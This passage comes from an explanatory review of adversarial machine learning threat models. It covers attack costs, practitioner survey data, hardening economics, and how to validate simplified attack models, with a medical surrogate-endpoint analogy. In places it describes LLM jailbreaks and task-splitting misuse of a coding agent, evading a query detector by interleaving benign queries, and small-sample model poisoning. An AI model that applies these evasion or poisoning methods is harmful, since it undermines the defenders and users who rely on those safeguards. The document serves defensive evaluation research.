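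All these cases predate the wide use of chatbots. Two company reports from 2025 suggest that people who attack language models also begin with simple methods. In January, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that malicious users of its Gemini model had tried slightly modified public jailbreaks, without success. In November, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' systems. The group claimed to be doing defensive security testing and split the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Neither method resembles a GCG suffix or a change to embeddings, and neither requires access to the model's weights. Companies can report only the misuse they detect, so these cases may also leave out the most capable attackers.

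### What an attack costs

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries it needs. Apruzzese and colleagues use data from a 2021 contest to show that this can be misleading. Competitors had 42 days to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector.

| Place | Queries | What is known about the effort |
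|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people, last entry on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Not published |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human work |

The winners made the fewest queries but may have spent the most time, and they relied on detailed knowledge of how browsers display web pages. The elapsed time somewhat overstates their effort, because they deliberately waited to see how their rivals did. For a criminal who pays for labour and can query freely, the fourth-placed method might be the cheapest.

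Many companies don't let attackers query their systems freely, though. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook filters spam in four layers. The first checks whether a program is operating the account, the second whether the account is fake or stolen, and the third whether it behaves like a spammer. Only the fourth, the layer that most research papers attack, checks the content of a post. A spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them, and the same post may get a different response the next time.

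Eykholt and colleagues tested a defence of this kind on CIFAR-10 photographs. Their attacker used Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs and sends many slightly different versions of one image. Against a hardened network, the attack succeeded in all 100 trials, after about 72 queries on average. When they added Blacklight, a detector that compares each query with the last 50, the attack succeeded in 13 trials before the detector raised an alert. This defence makes the search for a successful image easier to notice, but it doesn't make the network any harder to fool.

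An attacker who knows about the detector can get around it. Inserting 35 rounds of harmless queries between attack rounds raised the number of successes to 23, and Eykholt and colleagues report that longer gaps made the attack succeed almost every time. An attacker could also spread the queries over many accounts. Both methods take time or money, and an attacker who misjudges the detector's memory will be detected. Neither the detector nor a limit on queries helps if the attacker has a copy of the model and can run the search on that copy.

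### What practitioners report about access

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked people who build AI systems what outsiders can see and change. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners responded to an anonymous survey of 43 questions, though 70 of these practitioners completed only part of it. About half had models in production. The questions covered access to training data, models, inputs and outputs, and the size and origin of the data. Respondents with several projects were asked to describe one.

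The two most common answers were that outsiders can submit inputs and see the results (32.8%) and that they have no access (25.1%). Only 4.1% reported the access needed for a white-box evasion attack, in which outsiders have the model itself and can submit inputs to the deployed system. 34.6% reported the access needed for a black-box attack.

Grosse and colleagues then compared the number of queries that outsiders can make with the number that published attacks require.

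| Queries allowed or required | Respondents' systems | Black-box evasion papers | Model-stealing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

The remaining 19.1% of respondents didn't answer. Most of the evasion papers fall in the range that respondents reported least often, apart from the highest range, and Grosse and colleagues recommend more work on attacks that need fewer than 100 queries. However, an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where outsiders can make a million, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. About 24% of the systems would allow such an attack (the sum of the last three rows).

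Training data was harder to reach. Outsiders had no access to it in 71.6% of cases and full access in 6.6%. Yet many of the closed datasets included material from public sources, which an attacker could have altered before the company collected it. Of the 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues considered, 13 assumed that the attacker changes 10% to 30% of the training data. But 30.3% of respondents used no public data, and another 20.4% got less than a tenth of their data from public sources. For the rest, the public share is an upper limit on what an attacker could change this way, because nobody controls all the public sources a company uses. These results are another reason to doubt that attackers can change as much data as most poisoning papers assume.

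Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned third-party models. An attacker can plant a backdoor in such a model without access to the company's own data, so keeping that data private gives less protection than it seems to.

The survey describes permissions as practitioners understand them, but a leak or a misconfigured server can give outsiders much more access. In one MITRE ATLAS case, security researchers found source code and credentials of the face recognition company Clearview AI on a server that anyone could reach. Grosse and colleagues give a margin of error of about 6%, but that calculation assumes a random sample. They recruited through personal contacts, social media and online communities. They also left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so the results don't cover many of the companies that build on someone else's language model.

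### Should research follow the record?

Apruzzese and colleagues want the threat models used in research to be more realistic. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 89% considered only neural networks, 63% used images, and 20% experimented on real systems. They ask researchers to describe what the attacker knows about the whole system, not just the model at its centre, and to estimate the costs for attackers and defenders. They still consider it legitimate to study an attacker with perfect knowledge.

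Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, go further and argue that most companies shouldn't harden their models at present. Their reasoning rests on a simple comparison of costs. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost by hardening, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, while the hardened model makes no more errors on attacks than on other inputs. If an ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$, the two models cost the same when

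$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p = (1-A+z)\big(c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p\big)$$

Solving for $z$ gives the largest loss of accuracy that is worth accepting:

$$z = \frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p}$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this is $pA$. For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by at most 0.95 points, and many of the hardened models described earlier lost more than that. The extra cost of training makes hardening even less attractive.

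The acceptable loss in the same example rises to 8.7 points if a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, and to about 48 points if it costs a hundred times as much. Raff and colleagues accept that attacks can be far more expensive than ordinary errors, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan out of the lender's reach. They recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. They also discuss the antivirus product Cylance, which researchers evaded by adding text from its list of trusted programs to malware. Anyone could buy the product and study it at home, so hardening it was one of the few defences available.

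In a 2025 version of the paper, Raff and colleagues also call for benchmarks whose attack models apply better to real use. They treat this as separate from laboratory work on what models can and can't do, which they still value.

The weak point of the cost comparison is $p$, because the comparison treats the number of attacks as fixed, while attackers react to defences and prices. Raff and colleagues themselves warn that if companies improve only their ordinary security, attacks on the model will eventually become the easiest way in. On this view, sophisticated attacks are rare in the records because the alternatives are still easier, and past incidents understate the threat.

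The Go attack supports this concern, because finding the cyclic attack took a great deal of computing, but human experts can now play it from memory. A record of such a game would show a person's odd moves but not the search that found them. The jailbreaks that Google saw were copies too. A simple attack in an incident report may therefore be a copy of one that took much more effort to discover, and a defender who trains only on recorded attacks would prepare for it after it had spread.

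Estimates of how much effort an attack takes can also be wrong. In 2023 Raff and colleagues classed poisoning as unrealistic, partly because an attacker who has to change a lot of data could find easier ways to do harm. In 2025 Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to poison a model. Their result removes one reason to expect that nobody will poison deployed systems, though it doesn't show that anyone is doing so.

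## How to test whether a validated attack model extends

A successful validation covers only the attack, detector and data used in the experiment. Tong and colleagues also tested generalizability by running a collection of target attacks against each hardened detector. They counted an attack model as generalizable if the detector resisted all or most of those attacks. This test varies only the attack, so before using the model somewhere new, a defender also needs to know whether it works with other domains, features, types of detector and scales.

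Suppose a team has validated the simplified PDF attack with frozen conserved features, and now wants to use the same approach to harden a detector for malicious Word documents. It could proceed in this order:

1. State what the attack model is for.
2. List its false assumptions, and decide which are most likely to matter for Word documents.
3. Write down which result would count as a failure.
4. Choose target attacks that work in different ways, and hold some of them out.
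5. Harden one detector on the simplified attack and another on a target attack, and keep an unhardened one for comparison.
6. Match the attacks' budgets.
7. Vary the domain, features, type of detector and scale separately.
8. Run adaptive attacks against the finished detectors.

### Before the first experiment

What to measure depends on how the team will use the attack model. For hardening, the team needs to measure the gap between the two hardened detectors. To choose between products, it needs to compare rankings, and to bound the worst case, it needs to check containment.

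The list of assumptions suggests which attacks to try. For example, the corrected PDF model assumes that malware can't work without the frozen features. Word documents may offer an attacker another way to get the same effect, so testers should try at least one Word attack that doesn't use those features.

A failure criterion might be that the detector stops fewer than 80% of attacks or does more than 10 points worse than the one hardened on the target attack. Without a criterion, almost any improvement can pass for a success. Hardening on the plain simplified attack raised SL2013's robustness to EvadeML from 16% to 62%, which is a large gain but counts as a failure under both parts of this criterion.

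Tong and colleagues froze the conserved features only after the plain model had failed against EvadeML. That is a sensible way to improve a model, but EvadeML was then no longer an independent test of the revised model.

### Choosing target attacks

Attacks that work in different ways can give opposite answers about whether a defence helps, so testing with only one can mislead. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model, Qwen3-4B, with a version that had extra safety training. Within ten attempts per request, GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67% after the safety training, while PAIR's fell from 98% to 75%. The success rate of an attack that wraps requests in ready-made templates hardly changed, going from 86% to 83%.

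The team learns little from adding an attack that is very similar to one already in the test. Carlini and colleagues give the example of PGD and the Basic Iterative Method, which are nearly identical except that PGD starts from a random point. They also warn against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it, even if that was the strongest attack known, because training has tuned the defence to that attack. For a defence meant to work generally, they recommend extra tests such as rotations and random noise, provided that nobody trains the defence on them.

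The team should hold out a whole family of attacks, not just a few examples from each family. If it changes the attack model after seeing the held-out results, it needs new held-out attacks for the next test.

Evaluators should also combine results file by file. Carlini and colleagues point out that it isn't useful to learn that detector A resists attack X better while detector B resists attack Y better. If the attacker can try both attacks, a file counts as protected only if both fail on it.

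### Matching the budgets

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B. One had a success rate of 89% and the other, GCG, 31%. But the first attack generated 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one for judging, while GCG generated one answer. Even an attack that works only 1% of the time has a high chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts:

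$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 98\%$$

The two percentages measure different things, so they can't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well.

Attacks that make the same number of attempts can require very different amounts of computation, so Ehghaghi and colleagues count the arithmetic operations an attack requires. Running a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ operations. They plot the attack's success rate against the number of operations used and record how many the attack needs to reach 50%.

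Increasing the size of Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised this amount of computation from 20 to 400 trillion operations for GCG, but only from 8 to 23 trillion for the template attack. The template attack's success rate within ten attempts barely reflected this increase, falling from 99% to 94%.

A model with 14 times as many parameters takes about 14 times as much computation per pass, so most of GCG's twentyfold increase comes from running a larger model. When someone attacks a hosted model through a chat window, the company hosting it does that computation. A useful report gives the number of attempts, the amount of computation, and who does it.

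The hardening runs also need matching budgets. Dyrmishi and colleagues gave each attack the same number of training examples, which tests whether the examples are equally useful. A team deciding which attack to use its computing time on should also compare them at equal computing time, which lets the simplified attack supply many more examples.

### Errors in judging success

Someone also has to decide whether each attack succeeded. For jailbreaks, this is usually another language model. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge recognises a share $\text{TPR}$ of the real successes but wrongly reports a share $\text{FPR}$ of the failures as successes, the measured rate is on average

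$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, the judge recognises 76% of successes and mistakes 16% of failures for successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. For the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks 14 points less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

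They recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and attack. For malware, the sandbox fills the judge's role. If it misses malicious behaviour more often in one kind of document than in another, the team will underestimate how well the attack works on that kind.

### Changing the setting in steps

As in the tests of single assumptions, it's better to change one thing at a time where possible. The team could use separate experiments to switch from PDF to Word files, replace yes-or-no features with counts, and replace the support vector machine with a neural network. Switching to Word files will change some features anyway, but the team can keep the same type of detector and the same way of recording features.

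The stage of training can matter as much as the type of model. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, at four stages. GCG succeeded on 100% of requests to the raw model, 31% after training on example conversations, 52% after training on preferences between answers, and 54% after a final round of reinforcement learning. A developer who checked only the second stage would have overestimated the robustness of the finished model.

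In 2017, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* already advised researchers to vary the setting by evaluating defences on several datasets, because success on handwritten digits alone wasn't enough. Two years later, Carlini and colleagues asked those who propose a defence to say so if it works only for images, and otherwise to test it in at least one other domain, such as audio.

### Attacking the finished detectors

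A weak target attack makes any attack model look valid, because every hardened detector resists it. Carlini and colleagues list several ways to detect a weak attack. Allowing an attack to make larger changes should never lower its success rate, and an attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed. If doubling the number of steps makes an attack more successful, it had too few steps. If an attack that doesn't use gradients beats one that does, the defence is probably masking its gradients.

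An adaptive attacker must also look for reasons why this particular defence might fail. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which broke the thirteen defences mentioned earlier, the researchers first read each defence's paper for possible weaknesses. They then wrote a new objective for the attack to optimize and revised it after each failed attempt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) similarly asks researchers to test language-model defences against adaptive attackers with considerable resources.

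The adaptive test of an attack model should cover both hardened detectors, so that the team can tell whether a failure comes from the simplification.

Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, because some useless defences would pass every item and some of the strongest defences of the time didn't. They also recommend that other researchers repeat the evaluation, and complain that for every ten papers proposing new defences, only about one re-evaluated existing ones.

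### How certain a result from 100 files is

With the conserved features frozen, SL2013 resisted EvadeML on 87 of 100 files. If these were a random sample, a 95% Wilson interval would show which long-run rates are compatible with this result:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.87$, $n = 100$ and $z = 1.96$, the interval runs from about 79% to 92%. For the detector hardened on EvadeML, which resisted EvadeML on 96 of 100 files, the interval runs from 90% to 98%.

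The two detectors may still differ in quality even though their intervals overlap. Both were tested on the same 100 files, so we can compare them on the files where their results differed. One detector failed on 13 files and the other on 4, so their results differed on at least 9 files and at most 17. Even with 17, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 only about 5% of the time.

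The size of the gap is much less certain. If we treat the results as two separate samples, the gap could be from about 1 to 17 points. A team that had decided to accept a gap of up to 10 points couldn't say whether the attack model had passed. With 1,000 files and the same percentages, the range would be about 7 to 11 points, which still includes 10.

These intervals account only for chance variation in which files were selected. EvadeML's mutations are random, so another run might give a different number, and retraining the detector might too. The files also weren't a random sample of malware.

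### How many domains are enough

More files make the result for one domain more precise, but they give no information about other domains. Suppose an attack model fails in a share $q$ of all the domains where people might use it. The chance that it succeeds in all of $n$ randomly chosen domains is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $q$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

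| Domains tested, all successful | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The model could succeed in all three domains tested and still fail in more than half of all domains. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested three domains and found one clear failure, in Windows malware. Even if the partial protection for text counts as a success, one failure in three is compatible with a failure rate from about 1% to 91%.

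The formula also assumes a random sample, which published work doesn't provide. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose domains with constrained inputs, public data and an existing realistic attack. They needed the realistic attack for comparison, but this requirement excluded domains where nobody has built one, which is where defenders most need a simplified attack. Researchers may also be more likely to publish clear results than confusing ones.

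Counting each dataset as a separate domain makes the problem worse. The study's seven datasets include three botnets with the same kind of features and the same pair of attacks. If PGD works for one botnet, it will probably work for the next, so success on all three is much weaker evidence than success in three unrelated domains.

A team can rarely sample domains at random, but it can list the settings where it plans to use the attack model and test a random sample of them. The results support a claim about the listed settings. If the list has only one setting, the team should test that one.

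### How correlations mislead

Researchers sometimes measure many existing models under both attacks and report the correlation instead of running hardening experiments. A high correlation may depend more on which models they chose than on the attack.

Suppose a model's target result equals its simplified result plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the models' simplified results have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the correlation is

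$$r = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 10^2}}$$

The correlation is 0.95 for a varied collection with $\sigma = 30$ but 0.45 for a group of similar models with $\sigma = 5$, even though the predictions are off by the same amount in both cases. Adding a few undefended models and a few very robust ones would therefore raise the correlation without improving any prediction. Reporting the typical error in percentage points would avoid this problem.

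A high rank correlation may also be of little help in choosing between similar models. For plain harmful requests, Beyer and colleagues report a Kendall correlation of 0.83 across model families, which means that the plain requests put about 11 out of 12 pairs of models in the right order. But models that differ greatly are the easiest to order, and a developer choosing between two good candidates may have one of the pairs that the test gets wrong.

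Tests on closely related models also give weaker evidence that an attack model extends than tests on the same number of unrelated models. Beyer and colleagues list 24 published models, six of them versions of Mistral 7B, and they made twelve more by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B for different numbers of steps. Most of the 65 models in Che and colleagues' tampering study came from eight stages of eight training runs.

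If results from the same run have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, 64 models in groups of eight carry about as much information as

$$\frac{64}{1 + 7 \times 0.8} \approx 10$$

independent ones. The figure of 0.8 is only an illustration, but the effect can be large. For a measured correlation of 0.8 between two attacks, the 95% interval would be 0.69 to 0.87 with 64 independent models and 0.34 to 0.95 with ten.

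A strong correlation across model families may not hold within each family. Suppose three models from one family resist 20%, 25% and 30% of simplified attacks, but 15%, 12% and 9% of target attacks. Three models from a second family resist 70%, 75% and 80% of simplified attacks, but 60%, 57% and 54% of target attacks. The correlation across all six models is 0.96, but within each family the model that resists the most simplified attacks resists the fewest target attacks.

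Similarly, the L∞ test on image networks correctly separated hardened networks from undefended ones, but its ranking of the networks hardened on L∞ changes agreed only weakly with their ranking under the held-out attacks. The models used to check an attack model should therefore resemble the ones people will later choose between.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have worked on the same problem for decades. It can take years to find out whether a cancer drug helps patients live longer, so trials often use a surrogate endpoint, a measure available sooner, such as tumour size. *Validation of a Longitudinal Marker as a Surrogate* stresses that a surrogate endpoint needs statistical validation before anyone draws conclusions about survival from it.

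The best-known failure comes from heart medicine. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that a heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats, which can turn into a fatal rhythm. Drugs that suppress the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this on 1,498 patients with a recent heart attack and at least six extra beats an hour.

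According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 patients received encainide or flecainide, and 743 received a placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial after an average of ten months because patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5). Their risk of death from an abnormal heart rhythm was 3.6 times as high. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs had suppressed the extra heartbeats. A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early, with more deaths among the treated patients.

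The statistician Ross Prentice had proposed criteria for a valid surrogate in 1989. His aim was that a test for an effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. *Informed decision‐making* gives his version for the time until a clinical event. For attack models, let $Z$ be the defence, $S$ the result under the simplified attack and $T$ the result under the target attack. The key criterion then becomes

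$$\Pr(T \mid S, Z) = \Pr(T \mid S)$$

A model's result under the simplified attack must predict its result under the target attack, and once we know the first result, knowing which defence the model uses should not change the prediction. A change in the result under the simplified attack must also cause a change in the result under the target attack.

Two of the hardened Llama 3 models in *MIXAT* show how an attack model can violate the key criterion. Both refused every plain harmful request, but other attacks broke the one with continuous hardening much more easily. Someone who knew which defence each model used could have predicted this difference much better than someone who knew only the results for plain requests.

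Prentice's criteria are hard to check because a single trial usually has too little statistical power, as *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that meeting the criteria doesn't prove a causal link either, because the surrogate and the outcome may share a cause. For instance, training a language model to refuse more requests of every kind will lower the success rate of both plain requests and jailbreaks, without teaching the model to recognise a disguised request.

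Statisticians therefore also look at many trials together. *Uncertainty in the Bayesian meta-analysis of normally distributed surrogate endpoints* requires a correlation between the surrogate and the outcome in individual patients, and another between the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. The second is often called trial-level correlation.

The results of two attacks can correlate across files even when hardening that weakens one has no effect on the other. Suppose the simplified and target attacks both succeed on the same 60 of 100 files. Hardening then reduces the simplified attack's successes to 10 of those files, a 50-point improvement, but the target attack still succeeds on all 60. A file-level correlation remains because the target attack succeeds on every file where the simplified attack does.

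To measure the trial-level correlation, a team would harden many detectors, record how much each improves under both attacks, and check whether the detectors that improve more under one attack also improve more under the other. The comparisons should cover different datasets and types of detector, since eight stages of one training run are closer to one independent trial than to eight.

Testing with a stand-in attack can also miss a defense's real benefits. Detectors hardened on EvadeML resisted that attack well but mostly failed against MalGAN, so a developer who used MalGAN as the quick test would have discarded them.

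Medicine also has *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for the plans researchers write before a trial that relies on a surrogate. A similar plan for an attack model would state the evidence for the stand-in and the failure criterion before anyone runs the attacks.

### What to do after a failure

The pattern of failures suggests what to change. If the baseline also does badly, the team should first look at the features or the type of detector, as with the PDF detectors. Otherwise the attack model needs work, and comparing the direction and size of the changes the two attacks make may show what it lacks.

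When the simplified attack removes something that a working attack needs, the team can add a domain constraint, as Tong and colleagues did with conserved features. But not every true constraint helps. Making MoEvA2 obey the known rules about Windows programs barely changed its value for training. Tong and colleagues don't settle how much small changes to the set of conserved features matter, so the team should try several versions.

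If the real attack makes changes that the simplified attack never makes, the team has to change the simplified attack, because adding constraints only removes options. Rectangles worked better than small pixel changes against stickers, and embedding changes worked better on reworded requests than on the originals. The team should test any correction on attacks or domains that it didn't use to find that correction.

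The team can also narrow its claim, since a detector that resists attacks on PDF files with scripts may be useful even if the attack model fails for Word documents. Negative results also need evidence before they are extended to new cases. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended CAST's findings from heart attack patients to people with other heart conditions, often without direct evidence. Likewise, PGD's failure to protect one random forest against AIMED doesn't show that unrealistic attacks are useless for every malware detector.

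If none of this works, the remaining option is to train on the realistic attack, which may take less computation than expected. Tong and colleagues ran EvadeML on only 40 of their 5,586 malicious training files, and that was enough to make three detectors resist it on at least 96 of 100 test files. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe another way to reduce computation, adversarial fine-tuning, in which the model first trains on ordinary data and sees attacked examples only in the last passes. A detector hardened on one realistic attack can still be vulnerable to another, so it needs the same held-out tests.
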